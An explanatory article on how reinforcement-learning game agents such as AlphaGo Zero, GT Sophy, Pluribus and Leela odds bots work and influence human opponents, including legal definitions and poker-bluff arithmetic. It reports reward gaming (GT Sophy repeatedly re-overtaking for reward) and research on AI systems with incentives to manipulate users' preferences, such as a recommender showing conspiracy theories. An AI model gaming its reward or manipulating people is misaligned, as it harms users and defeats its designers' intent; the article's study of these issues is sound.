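# How machine-learning game agents influence the people who play against them

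## How a trained game agent chooses its moves

A game agent is a computer program that plays a game by choosing its own moves. For decades programmers wrote the rules for choosing moves by hand. Many of the strongest agents now learn them through reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program plays a very large number of games and an algorithm adjusts it towards the choices that led to a better score. People face these agents in online Go, exhibition matches, laboratory experiments and PlayStation racing games. They respond much as they would to any opponent, by folding a hand, trusting an offer, copying an opening, giving up or playing another round. The agent makes its moves without a person approving each one, and often nobody could predict what it will do next.

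Four terms describe how such an agent works. The *state* is the situation at one moment, such as the stones on a Go board and whose turn it is. An *action* is a move available in that state. The *policy*, written π, is the rule that maps what the agent observes to the probability of each possible action. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) restates the standard definition, under which a policy may also be deterministic, with a single action for each state. In the agents described here, the policy is a neural network, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers called parameters. The agent is trained to maximize its *reward*, a number such as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

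Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. *Behaviour Distillation* (2024) gives the usual formula, which in slightly simpler notation is:

J(π) = E[ Σ γ^t r_t ]

Here r_t is the reward at step t, Σ adds up the rewards over the game, and E is the average over all the games that could unfold when the agent follows π. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward 200 steps away is worth about 13% of the same reward now. In a board game the reward is usually zero until the end. If γ is 1 and the final reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, then J = P(win) − P(loss). The average is over games against the opponents the designers supplied, so a policy that does best against one set of opponents may do badly against another.

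### One move of Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid, and the one who controls more of the board wins. The company DeepMind built a Go program called AlphaGo Zero in 2017. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes in detail how the program takes a position and chooses a move.

The program first encodes the position as a stack of grids of numbers. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, the more general successor, which takes 17 such grids for Go. Eight mark the current player's stones in the present position and the seven before it, eight mark the opponent's, and one records which colour is to move. The network receives only these grids, which don't include the opponent's name, rating or thinking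 time.

The network computes two outputs from the grids. One is p, a list of 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The other is v, an estimate of the final result on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). A v of 0.2 corresponds to a 60% chance of winning.

The program could stop there and play the move with the highest p. Instead it runs a Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores possible continuations and keeps count of them. In training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation starts from the actual position and steps forward, at every point taking the move with the largest value of

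Q + c × P / (1 + N).

Q is the average of v over the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. P is the network's own probability for the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The factor c sets the weight of the second term, a bonus for moves that the network rates highly but the search has hardly explored, which shrinks as visits accumulate. When a simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the program updates Q and N along the path that led there.

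The program then plays each candidate move with probability proportional to N^(1/τ), where N is the move's visit count and the "temperature" τ controls how much chance remains. Suppose three moves drew 1,000, 500 and 100 visits. At τ = 1 their probabilities are 62.5%, 31.25% and 6.25%. At τ = 0.5 the first move's probability rises to about 79%, and it approaches 100% as τ approaches 0. The search makes the program much stronger. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means a 75% chance of winning, Silver and colleagues rated the network alone at 3,055 and the full program at 5,185.

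The network plays both sides in those simulated continuations. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes this as modelling the opponent with the agent's own policy, with the roles reversed. AlphaGo Zero therefore plans against an opponent like itself even when it is playing a beginner. The beginner's habit of chasing captures affects its planning only through the moves already on the board.

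### What the reward leaves out

AlphaGo Zero's only reward in training is +1 for a win or −1 for a loss at the end of each game, regardless of the margin or whether the loser enjoyed the game or felt humiliated. The objective J doesn't include these feelings, so the reward itself doesn't push the policy to cause or avoid them. Discouraging opponents could still help an agent win if it led them into mistakes, but the agent can learn this only from opponents capable of discouragement, and AlphaGo Zero trained against copies of itself.

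Designers can add other goals to the reward. Sony's agent GT Sophy drives cars in the PlayStation game Gran Turismo, and its developers wanted its driving to feel human, according to Top Gear's *Artificial intelligence might doom us, but it’s making racing games better* (2023). Besides rewarding speed, they rewarded each overtake and penalised the agent each time a rival got past. At one point GT Sophy repeatedly overtook a car, let it back through and overtook it again, because each overtake earned another reward. Nobody had designed this behaviour, which would have baffled a person driving the other car, and the developers had to change the reward.

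*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour from across machine learning and traces many of them to the same gap between what designers intend and the objective they specify. In GT Sophy's case, the developers wanted human-like racing, but the agent's reward increased with overtakes.

### Where training opponents come from

J is an average over games, so the agent needs an opponent to play. In self-play, its opponents are copies or earlier versions of itself. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. *Reinforcement Learning* warns that an agent that practises only against its current self may overfit, becoming good at beating one particular opponent and little else. The remedy it describes is to store past versions of the agent and choose opponents from among them. Population training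 goes further by having several different agents play one another, as DeepMind did for AlphaStar, its agent for the strategy game StarCraft II.

Agents can also learn from records of human games. The first AlphaGo learned to predict experts' moves before it improved through self-play. To find out what such records contribute, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of AlphaGo Zero's design on human games from the online server KGS. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-trained network did, but within 24 hours of training the self-trained player was beating it. The researchers suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy qualitatively different from human play. If so, people who play against it face an opponent that is less familiar as well as stronger.

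This kind of training no longer requires a large laboratory. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, reported that his program KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo after training for 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors. ELF OpenGo, a replication of AlphaZero, had needed thousands of processors for two weeks. Recent work such as *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) still builds on AlphaZero and KataGo.

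### A short history

TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM in the early 1990s, was an early success for neural networks and self-play. Deep Blue, which beat the human world chess champion in 1997, relied on hand-made evaluation and fast search. AlphaGo defeated the European Go champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. Move 37 of the second game against Lee was so unconventional that Go players suspected the operator had made a mistake, as DeepMind's David Silver recalls in an interview that Dharna and colleagues reprint. Professionals later changed how they play. In poker, Libratus beat champions at the two-player game in 2017, and Pluribus beat professionals at the six-player game in 2019. The main papers on AlphaStar and on OpenAI Five, which played the team game Dota 2, also appeared in 2019, and Sony's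 paper on GT Sophy followed in 2022.

Machine-learned opponents reached commercial games soon afterwards. O'Brien's Associated Press article *AI learns to outsmart humans in video games* covered GT Sophy's trial release in Gran Turismo 7 in early 2023. The world's best players still finished ahead of it, but average players could expect a hard race and could adjust the difficulty. Later that year, Top Gear described riders in the MotoGP series and drivers in the forthcoming Forza Motorsport that were also trained by machine learning. The new Forza drivers had developed about 85 driving lines for each circuit, compared with three in earlier games.

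### Frozen agents, adaptive agents and other software

AlphaGo Zero plays matches as a frozen agent, meaning that its parameters stay fixed after training. Two people who reach the same position by the same recent moves therefore face the same move probabilities. An adaptive agent, by contrast, keeps changing in response to its opponent.

Players can find it hard to tell whether an agent is learning during play or only responding to the history in its input. For example, a bargaining agent with fixed parameters can treat a generous player and a stingy one quite differently if its input includes the last fifty rounds. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) describes adaptiveness as self-learning during use, so that the same inputs may produce different results than before. This provides a usable test, which the bargaining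 agent fails because it acts the same way when given the same fifty rounds. GT Sophy's trial release is an in-between case. Sony planned to gather feedback and return to testing, so players' reactions could reach the agent through its developers.

A rule-based bot is a computer player whose behaviour someone wrote by hand. In older racing games, a designer drew a line around the track and the cars followed it, returning to it after any collision. Some programs are harder to classify. The 2016 version of the chess program Stockfish judged positions by hand-made features such as king safety and pawn structure, but its developers set the weights of those features partly by automatic tuning. It still seems better to call it rule-based, because people chose which features it would measure.

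An engine for study may use the same network as an opponent, but a student who asks the engine for the best move then decides what to do with it, while an opponent's move takes effect on the board at once. The European Commission distinguishes recommendations from decisions in a similar way, and adds that a recommendation becomes a decision once software applies it automatically. Matchmaking programs and difficulty settings determine whom or what a player will face, but make no moves in the game.

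### Is a game agent an automated decision system?

An automated decision system turns inputs into choices that affect people, without a person approving each choice. A game agent fits this definition because it takes in a position and selects a move that its human opponent must respond to, and nobody approves the move first. A rule-based bot also fits, since the definition doesn't require learning. An engine used for study doesn't fit as long as the student makes the decisions.

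The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines its subject very broadly, as "any technology that either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers", and the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that systems of fixed rules can count. But the directive applies only to administrative decisions by federal departments, meaning those that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, so it does not cover moves in a game.

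California's legal definition of an automated decision system, given in the California Department of Technology's *High Risk Automated Decision Systems ADS Report 2025* (2026), requires that the system materially affect natural persons. An agent that plays friendly games of Go probably wouldn't meet this requirement. A poker agent that wins a player's rent money might, but the statute also requires "simplified output" such as a score or a recommendation, and a bet doesn't fit that phrase well.

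The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates "AI systems", and a trained game agent fits that category well. Article 3(1) covers machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy and infer from their inputs, for explicit or implicit objectives, how to generate outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments". According to the European Commission, a system has enough autonomy if it can produce an output that no human manually controls or exactly specifies. Adaptiveness after deployment is optional, so frozen agents can qualify. The Commission's examples of explicit objectives include a cumulative reward, and its list of learning techniques includes reinforcement learning. Decisions are one of the four named kinds of output. Virtual environments include digital spaces, such as, surely, a Go server.

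The same guidelines exclude from the definition a chess program that combines hand-written evaluation with minimax search, which assumes the opponent will always find the most damaging reply. A rule-based bot can therefore be an automated decision system in the ordinary sense without being an AI system under the Act. The boundary is unclear, however, because the Commission elsewhere lists search methods among the techniques that do count, and automatic tuning like Stockfish's makes it less clear still. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Meeting the definition also has few consequences by itself, since the Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act.

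Article 3(1) sets a low threshold for "influence". Placing a stone on a virtual board influences a virtual environment, whether or not the person who sees it plays differently.

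## What it means for an agent to influence an opponent

The AI Act's sense of "influence" is too broad for studying players because it covers every move by every agent. To find out how an agent influences a human opponent, a researcher has to ask what that person would have done otherwise.

*Influence*, in this narrower sense, is the difference between what a player does or feels and what they would have done or felt had the agent followed a stated alternative policy. Let Y be some outcome, such as the number of games a person plays in a week. The average influence of policy π, compared with an alternative π′, is

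E[Y | players face π] − E[Y | players face π′]

Nobody can observe both terms of this difference for the same person in the same week, but a researcher can estimate its average by randomly assigning players to the two policies. *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019), which proposed studying machines much as biologists study animals, put randomised experiments among the field's central methods. The average can still hide effects on individuals. If an agent encourages half of its opponents and discourages the other half equally, the average is zero.

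### Compared with what?

Suppose a beginner plays five games a week against a strong agent. She would have played eight against a weak bot that she sometimes beat, and two if there were no agent on the server and she had to wait for other people to log in. The strong agent therefore reduced her play by three games a week compared with the weak bot, and increased it by three compared with no agent. The claim "this agent discourages beginners" is incomplete until someone names the alternative.

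An empty server fits the definition if we treat it as the policy of never joining a game. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) similarly includes doing nothing among the actions available to its model of an AI system that can change its user's preferences.

Comparing a player with herself before she met the agent is a flawed way to measure its influence. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains that people change anyway, and that many of the changes are good for them. A beginner's fiftieth game, for example, is usually better than her first, whoever the opponent was. The paper points instead to attempts to estimate how people would have changed without the system. This is awkward in a two-player game, because removing the opponent also removes the game. The sensible alternative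 to compare against depends on the decision being made. A studio choosing between two bots should compare the bots, while a parent may care more about how playing the game compares with an evening without it.

### What can change

An agent's most immediate effect is on the player's next choice, such as whether to fold a hand or accept an offer. Nearly every move affects that choice. In Go, for example, a player's reply depends on where the agent placed its last stone.

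An agent can also change someone's strategy over many games. This is harder to measure, because a player may adjust to one opponent without changing how she plays in general. Researchers can tell the two apart by having her play a different opponent afterwards.

An agent may also change what players believe about it ("it never bluffs") or about themselves ("I'm no good at this"). It may affect their mood and motivation, including whether they want another game. The game's log records choices, but researchers usually have to ask players about their beliefs and moods.

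The 2024 model by Carroll and colleagues combines preferences, beliefs and emotions into a single "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects how a person evaluates what happens. This suits their mathematics, but for game players it helps to separate the effects, because they can go in opposite directions. For example, someone might lose ten games in a row and play better as a result, yet be convinced that she has got worse.

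### Incidental, instrumental and designed influence

An agent's influence on an opponent is *instrumental* if training favoured it because the opponent's response raised the agent's reward. It is *designed* if the people who built or deployed the agent intended it. The same effect can be both instrumental and designed. Influence that is neither is *incidental*.

Research on agents' incentives helps to make the instrumental kind precise. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw a decision problem as a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Let D be the agent's decision, U its total reward and X something else in the diagram, such as an opponent's response. Now imagine giving X the value it would have had under some other decision d, while the agent's actual decision stays as it was in every other respect. Write U with this change as U(X_d). There is an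 *instrumental control incentive* on X if, for every optimal policy,

E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

for some d. The expectations are conditional on what the agent observes when it decides. In words, the decision matters to the reward through its effect on X. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from D through X to U.

One example is a program that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect later clicks, so the program may have an incentive to change those opinions. The designers could instead reward the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. The reward would then no longer depend on the user's changed opinions, though the posts might still change them as a side effect.

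In a single hand of poker, an agent can win chips by making a bet that causes the opponent to fold. The bet may also irritate the opponent, but if play ends after that hand, the irritation brings no further reward, so the agent has no incentive to cause it. If the two play another hundred hands and irritation leads the opponent to make careless calls, the agent can also win chips by irritating the opponent, which gives it an incentive to do so.

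What an agent learns therefore depends on how many future steps count towards its reward in training. In a toy example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. He dislikes this at first, and the system loses 100 points, but the exposure changes his tastes and each later showing earns 100. Over more than two steps, the policy with the highest total reward always shows him the theories. A game agent's effect on an opponent may likewise take many rounds to benefit the agent, and training can favour the effect for that later benefit only if those rounds count towards the reward.

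Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that drawing the diagrams requires already knowing where the arrows go, and that the arrows alone don't show how strong an incentive is or how it compares with another.

An agent may also have an incentive without learning to act on it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive "present" if the behaviour would improve performance, "revealed" if the learning algorithm would learn the behaviour at better than chance rates given enough capacity and experience, and "pursued" if the trained system does it. A learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because it had too little data or too small a network, or by chance.

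The researchers tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own past self. Defecting earns more reward in the current round, while cooperating makes the next round better. They set the discount factor to zero, so that only the current round should count, and expected the agent to defect. Basic learning algorithms generally did, although a common one, Q-learning, sometimes did not. Cooperation could become frequent when the researchers added population-based training, which repeatedly replaces the worst fifth of a group of learners with copies from the best fifth. Learners were ranked on their rewards over several rounds, so the ranking could favour cooperative learners even though each one was trained only to maximise its immediate reward.

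A poker developer could make the same mistake by training an agent on single hands and then keeping the version that won most over a long match. This could favour versions whose play in one hand affects later ones, which the stated reward doesn't count.

Krueger and colleagues also tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner would benefit from the changes it had made. This worked in their simple tests but not in their simulation of content recommendation. Changing a poker agent's opponent after every hand during training would apply the same idea.

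### Two meanings of "deliberate"

People who ask whether an agent affected its opponent deliberately may be asking whether its training favoured the effect or whether its designers wanted it, and these questions can have different answers.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) proposes a definition of intention, which covers the agent's side of influence. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under a different action would make that action just as good for the agent. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to get the money, because he would have had no reason to start the fire if the money were coming anyway. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still have had a reason to start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy it, even if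 he knew it would happen.

The same test applies to a large bluff. If the opponent were certain to fold to a small bet too, the small bet would work just as well, so the agent makes the large bet to get the fold. In a single hand, irritating the opponent is not a reason for the bet, because the agent would still make it if the opponent were going to be irritated anyway.

The researchers applied a behavioural version of the test to CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. One agent had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin had not been its reason for running right. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, did change course. The designers wanted both agents to collect coins. GT Sophy's repeated overtaking also came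 from a gap between what its designers wanted and what it learned to do.

Designers can also foresee an effect without seeking it. A studio may know that a very strong agent will drive some beginners away and release it anyway for other reasons. The studio didn't design that effect, but it may still be to blame for it. Rahwan and colleagues compare this to a dog bite, for which we hold the owner responsible.

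Four cases show how these distinctions work.

AlphaGo's Move 37 was a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge. Go players learn to make that kind of move on the third or fourth line. In the interview that Dharna and colleagues reprint, David Silver says that the idea is now part of Go knowledge. He adds that professionals study the corner openings AlphaGo Zero found in training, and that some have become standard in top competitions. This copying couldn't raise either program's reward, which came from its own training games. Silver describes the new patterns as discoveries of the program, which suggests that DeepMind hadn't planned to teach them, so the influence appears to be incidental.

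In poker, a bluff is a bet on a weak hand that profits when the opponent folds. If folds by copies of a poker agent raised its reward in self-play, the influence is instrumental, even though the developers may have wanted only a strong player. Dharna and colleagues say that Libratus made very large bets that weren't part of top-level poker at the time, so its developers are very unlikely to have copied this from the best human players.

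Suppose researchers reward an agent whenever a person picks the left of two buttons, and the agent learns to steer people to that button. The influence is instrumental because the person's choice produces the agent's reward. It is also designed, because the researchers chose that reward to get this effect.

A studio may add bots that miss most of their shots so that new players sometimes win and keep playing. This is the usual explanation for the bots in the shooter PUBG. Such a bot can follow fixed rules and have no reward, so the studio designs its influence on players, but that influence isn't instrumental for the bot.

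### Can self-play produce an agent that aims at people?

AlphaGo Zero trained only against itself, and it is natural to think that an agent like that can't aim at influencing people. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. The agent never met a person in training.
2. Training can select only for effects that occurred in training.
3. So training did not select for any of the agent's effects on people.
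4. The designers did not seek any effect on people either.
5. So the agent's effects on people are incidental.

The argument fails without the premise about the designers, because a studio could train an agent purely in self-play and then release a weak early version to keep beginners happy.

AlphaGo Zero trained without any contact with people, but the separation is less clear for agents that begin with human game records, as the first AlphaGo did. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system can learn manipulative behaviour by imitating human data, even if nothing in its objective calls for it. A network that imitates poker records may copy bluffs that players had already learned to keep using because they worked on other people.

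Selection can also happen after training. Rahwan and colleagues borrow four questions that the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen asked about animal behaviour: what mechanism produces it, how it develops in the individual, what function it serves and how it evolved. For machines, the question about function includes why some systems spread while others disappear, which happens partly because companies keep and copy what succeeds with users. If a studio trains ten agents in self-play and releases the one that testers play against longest, the testers' reactions have helped choose the policy, even though no person took part in training. If the studio wanted people to play longer, the increase in playing time is a designed effect.

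A more direct objection is that training selects for kinds of effect, such as an opponent folding to a large bet, and a new opponent can respond in the same way whether it is a network or a person. Suppose self-play favoured large bets because they made copies of the agent fold. If a person then folds to a large bet, it would be odd to call this effect incidental, since it is the same response to the same bet and wins the agent the same chips. The objection seems right, so step 3 doesn't follow from the first two.

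Self-play can't select for effects that depend on something copies lack, and a frozen copy of a poker network doesn't get tired, ashamed or angry after a bad hand. It may also weigh losses differently from a person. *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) simulates simple games between reward-maximising agents and models of people built on prospect theory, a theory of how people choose under risk. With a typical value from that theory, a loss weighs 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. No people took part, and the researchers don't offer the model as a prediction of behaviour. But it suggests one way people may play differently from copies, since a person who hates losing may fold a hand that would be worth calling on average.

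Suppose a larger bet raises the folding rate from 30% to 50% among copies of the agent, and from 30% to 65% among people. Training could have favoured the bet because it made copies fold 20 percentage points more often. The other 15 points come from something about people that was absent from training, so that part of the influence is incidental, even though it wins the agent more chips. This division is rough, because a person and a copy can fold equally often for different reasons.

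An agent trained only against copies of itself may have learned to make opponents fold, but it can't have learned to do so by exploiting human fear. If its bets do exploit fear, training didn't select them for that effect. An agent that keeps learning from human opponents could learn to exploit fear, since people are then part of its training.

### What evidence would show the kind of influence

A randomised comparison can show that an agent changes how people play, for example by making them fold more often. Determining whether that change is incidental, instrumental or designed also requires evidence about the agent's training and its designers.

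To show that an effect is instrumental, a researcher could start by checking whether the agent's training reward rose when opponents responded in the relevant way. Retraining the agent with that response held fixed would give much stronger evidence. For example, a researcher could retrain a poker agent against opponents who ignore the size of the bet when deciding whether to fold. If the agent stops making large bluffs, the opponents' response to bet size was part of the reason for them. This follows the behavioural test from Ward and colleagues, which looks for a change in policy once the outcome is guaranteed. The test will often require retraining because a frozen agent can't adapt to a change it doesn't observe.

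The test also requires changing only one thing. In one of their examples, GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. GPT-4 more likely refused because the added sentence made the request look more dangerous, but a naive reading of the test would imply that it had originally translated the text in order to teach him. In a game, a researcher who changes how opponents respond should check that nothing else in the agent's input has changed.

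Evidence that an effect was designed comes from people and their records: planning documents, the terms of the reward, and the measurements a studio used to choose which version to release. An effect's classification can change over time. If a studio discovers by accident that a bot keeps people playing and retains it for that reason, the effect is designed from then on, even if the bot's parameters stay the same.

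An incidental effect is the hardest to establish because a researcher has to rule out both of the other explanations. This is feasible for AlphaGo Zero because DeepMind published how it trained the system. For many commercial systems it isn't, since companies keep their code and models secret and, as Rahwan and colleagues observe, outsiders may see only the inputs and outputs.

Some of an agent's effects would be unpredictable even with complete access to the agent. A later review, *Human-machine social systems* (2024), argues that when many people and machines interact, the collective outcome can't be deduced from the behaviour of either alone. In Go, every professional who adopts one of AlphaGo Zero's openings gives rivals a reason to prepare for that opening, even if they have never looked at the program's games.

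## Exploiting an opponent's habits and shaping how they adapt

Suppose a poker player folds too often when facing a large bet. An agent could ignore this and play a strategy that is safe against anyone, or it could bluff more and profit from the extra folds. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, *equilibrium play* guarantees a minimum expected result against any opponent. *Exploitation* means departing from equilibrium play to profit from an opponent's predictable mistakes. This is risky because the departure is usually a mistake too, and the opponent may learn to punish it.

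### One bluff in numbers

The pot holds 100 chips. The agent is equally likely to have a hand that is certain to win or one that is certain to lose, and only the agent knows which. It can bet 100 chips or check (decline to bet). If it checks, the better hand wins the pot. If it bets, the human can fold and give up the pot, or call by matching the bet.

The agent always bets its winners, so its policy comes down to one number, b, the share of its losing hands that it bets. The human's policy comes down to c, the share of bets they call. A winning hand earns the agent 100 when the human folds and 200 when the human calls, or 100 + 100c on average. A bluff earns 100 when the human folds and loses 100 when the human calls, or 100 − 200c on average. A losing hand that checks earns nothing. The agent's average per hand is therefore

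V = ½(100 + 100c) + ½b(100 − 200c)

A call risks 100 to win 200, the pot plus the agent's bet, so it breaks even if one bet in three is a bluff. The agent bets all its winners, so at equilibrium it reaches that proportion by betting half its losers. With b = ½, the terms in c cancel and V is 75 however often the human calls. The human's equilibrium calling rate is also one half, because a bluff then breaks even and the agent can't gain by bluffing more or less.

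If the human folds 70% of the time (c = 0.3), each bluff earns 40 on average, so the agent does best by betting every losing hand. Its average rises to 65 + 20 = 85, which leaves the human with 15 of the pot instead of 25. Half of the agent's bets are now bluffs, so the human gives up an average of 50 by folding instead of calling.

If the human works this out and calls every bet, the agent's winning hands earn 200 and its bluffs lose 100, for an average of 50. Equilibrium play would still average 75.

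| Agent's policy | Human calls 30% | Human calls 50% | Human calls 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never bluffs | 65 | 75 | 100 |
| Bluffs with half its losers | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Bluffs with every loser | 85 | 75 | 50 |

Bluffing with every losing hand earns 10 chips a hand more than equilibrium play while the human folds too often, but 25 fewer once the human always calls. The agent would gain an extra 1,000 chips over a hundred hands of exploitation, then lose that gain within forty hands of the human's change. An agent that noticed the change could stop bluffing and earn 100 chips a hand, but the human should then fold to every bet. A smaller departure from equilibrium carries less risk. Bluffing with three quarters of losing hands earns 80 chips a hand against the frequent folder and 62.5 against someone who always calls.

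Exploitation can influence people without changing their habits. The frequent folder folds to 70% of bets from either agent. The exploiting agent bets every hand, while the equilibrium agent bets three hands in four, so over a hundred hands the person folds 70 times against the exploiter and about 52 times against the equilibrium agent. If the person later learns to call, the same policy has influenced them further, and the agent loses chips as a result.

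### Poker agents that ignored their opponents' habits

In the bluffing game, every calling rate does equally well against equilibrium play, but full poker offers many more ways to make costly mistakes. In *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2019) point out that equilibrium play wins on average against an opponent who makes mistakes in a complex game, without the player having to look for them. According to their paper, every superhuman agent for a two-player zero-sum game up to that time came from trying to approximate an equilibrium. Their two reasons for not exploiting opponents instead are that the exploiter becomes exploitable, except in certain restricted cases, and that outside small games, existing methods had to observe an opponent for too long to compete with human players.

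The two-player poker program Libratus shows how robust the equilibrium approach can be. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues reprint, Noam Brown recalls that at the end of each day his team gave the professionals a log of every hand the program had held. Poker players normally see perhaps a third of an opponent's hands, but the professionals lost even with this extra information. Theory would lead us to expect this, because knowing that an opponent bluffs with half its losing hands doesn't reveal whether it is bluffing now.

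Brown also remembers a professional thinking for five minutes when Libratus bet everything into a pot of $100 or $200. Libratus made some bets of around $10,000. The bluffing game helps to explain why such bets are hard to answer. If the pot stays at 100 and the bet grows to 10,000, the equilibrium agent bluffs with 99% of its losing hands, so nearly half of its bets are bluffs. Yet the human should call only about 1% of the time, because each call risks so much to win so little. The agent's average winnings rise from 75 to 99.5. In real poker the human sometimes holds the winning hand, which makes huge bets riskier, and Brown stresses that they work only in the right situations and with the right balance of hands.

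Brown and Sandholm built Pluribus for six-player poker, where playing an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player won't lose on average. They illustrate the problem with a game in which each player picks a point on a ring and tries to be as far as possible from the others. Any evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many of them, and players who each work one out separately probably won't end up evenly spaced. Brown and Sandholm therefore set a practical goal for Pluribus of consistently beating elite professionals.

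Pluribus learned through self-play, using counterfactual regret minimisation. After each simulated hand, the algorithm goes back over one player's decisions and calculates how much more or less each alternative would have earned. It adds the difference to a running total for that action, called its regret, and gives actions with higher regret a higher probability. In two-player zero-sum games, the average of the resulting strategies approaches an equilibrium, but with six players it may not. The main computation took eight days on one 64-core server and would have cost about $144 at cloud prices.

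Before it acts, Pluribus calculates how it would play every hand it could be holding. This keeps its bets balanced, because opponents would learn to fold if it bet only with the best hand. Its search also allows for opponents who change their style. Beyond a certain depth, it lets each player continue in any of four ways, including one that leans towards folding, one towards calling and one towards raising. These four continuations don't depend on how a particular opponent has behaved, so someone who folded too often all week would face the same strategy as everyone else.

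Brown and Sandholm recruited 13 professionals, each of whom had won more than $1 million, to play in groups of five against one copy of Pluribus. They played 10,000 hands over 12 days and shared $50,000 according to performance. Each player kept the same alias throughout, so the professionals could study the program's tendencies. Pluribus won an average of 0.048 big blinds per hand (a big blind is a forced bet that sets the stakes). The researchers call this a very high win rate, but its standard error was 0.025, so the true rate could be much lower. In a separate test, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, which beat the two men by an average of 0.032 big blinds per hand, with a standard error of 0.015. Ferguson lost less than Elias, possibly because of luck, skill, or his tendency to fold in difficult situations he didn't recognise.

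Brown told Discover magazine, in *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold’em*, that Pluribus wins even when professionals have time to observe its strategy and adapt. The experiment supports this for 12 days of play. Over longer periods, people have learned to beat other agents. Brown and Sandholm note that this happened with the Dota 2 and StarCraft II agents as people gained experience against them, and suggest it may be because those agents' training methods weren't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. Pluribus has no such guarantee in the six-player game either, so people could learn to beat it too.

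### Chess programs that play for human mistakes

Even in chess, where no information is hidden, a program can choose between the soundest move and the move most likely to lead a person into a mistake. This choice matters most when the program gives odds, which means starting the game without one or more of its pieces. A program without its queen is losing against perfect play whatever move it makes, so a search that expects perfect replies has little reason to set problems that a person might fail to solve.

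Volunteers made the Leela odds bots by adapting Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on the ideas behind AlphaZero, to play with fewer pieces than their opponents. McShane (2025) reports in *Man and machine* that one of them beat Hikaru Nakamura, the world number two, by 14–2 in online blitz while playing without a knight. Masters have also lost games that they started a rook or queen ahead.

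Grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs the bots on his home computers and tunes their settings. In *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, he explains that they began as the ordinary program with a setting called contempt, which makes it treat the opponent as weaker than itself. The larger improvements came after volunteers trained networks specifically for odds games. The volunteers had an ordinary Leela network play between 100,000 and 500,000 games, with pieces missing, against learner models, which are networks that imitate people. Another contributor to the discussion adds that the two sides never swap colours. The new network therefore learns strong play for one colour and human play for the other, which helps the search find moves that people are likely to miss.

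Training alone didn't solve the problem, because searching could still lead the program to reject a good trap. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, tested an odds program, playing without its queen, against a fixed opponent. It won 35% of the time when it searched 800 positions per move, but only 25% when it searched 20,000. With the deeper search, the program found the opponent's best defences and planned as if the opponent would find them too.

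Joshi's solution changes how the search selects the opponent's moves. An ordinary tree search keeps shifting its visits towards the replies that turn out best for the opponent. Search-contempt does this for a fixed number of visits and then freezes the proportions. Suppose the limit is ten, and the search has tried a natural-looking capture seven times and a quiet defensive move three times. If further search shows that the capture loses, an ordinary search would turn to the defensive move and abandon the trap, whereas search-contempt would still select the capture 70% of the time. The program still searches its own moves in the usual way.

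With this change, the win rate rose from 58% at 800 positions to 82% at 20,000. Joshi also credits the method with a gain of about 150 Elo points against people online. The contributor to Kaufman's discussion says the bots now split their effort between this search and an ordinary one, because always assuming a weak opponent led to blunders.

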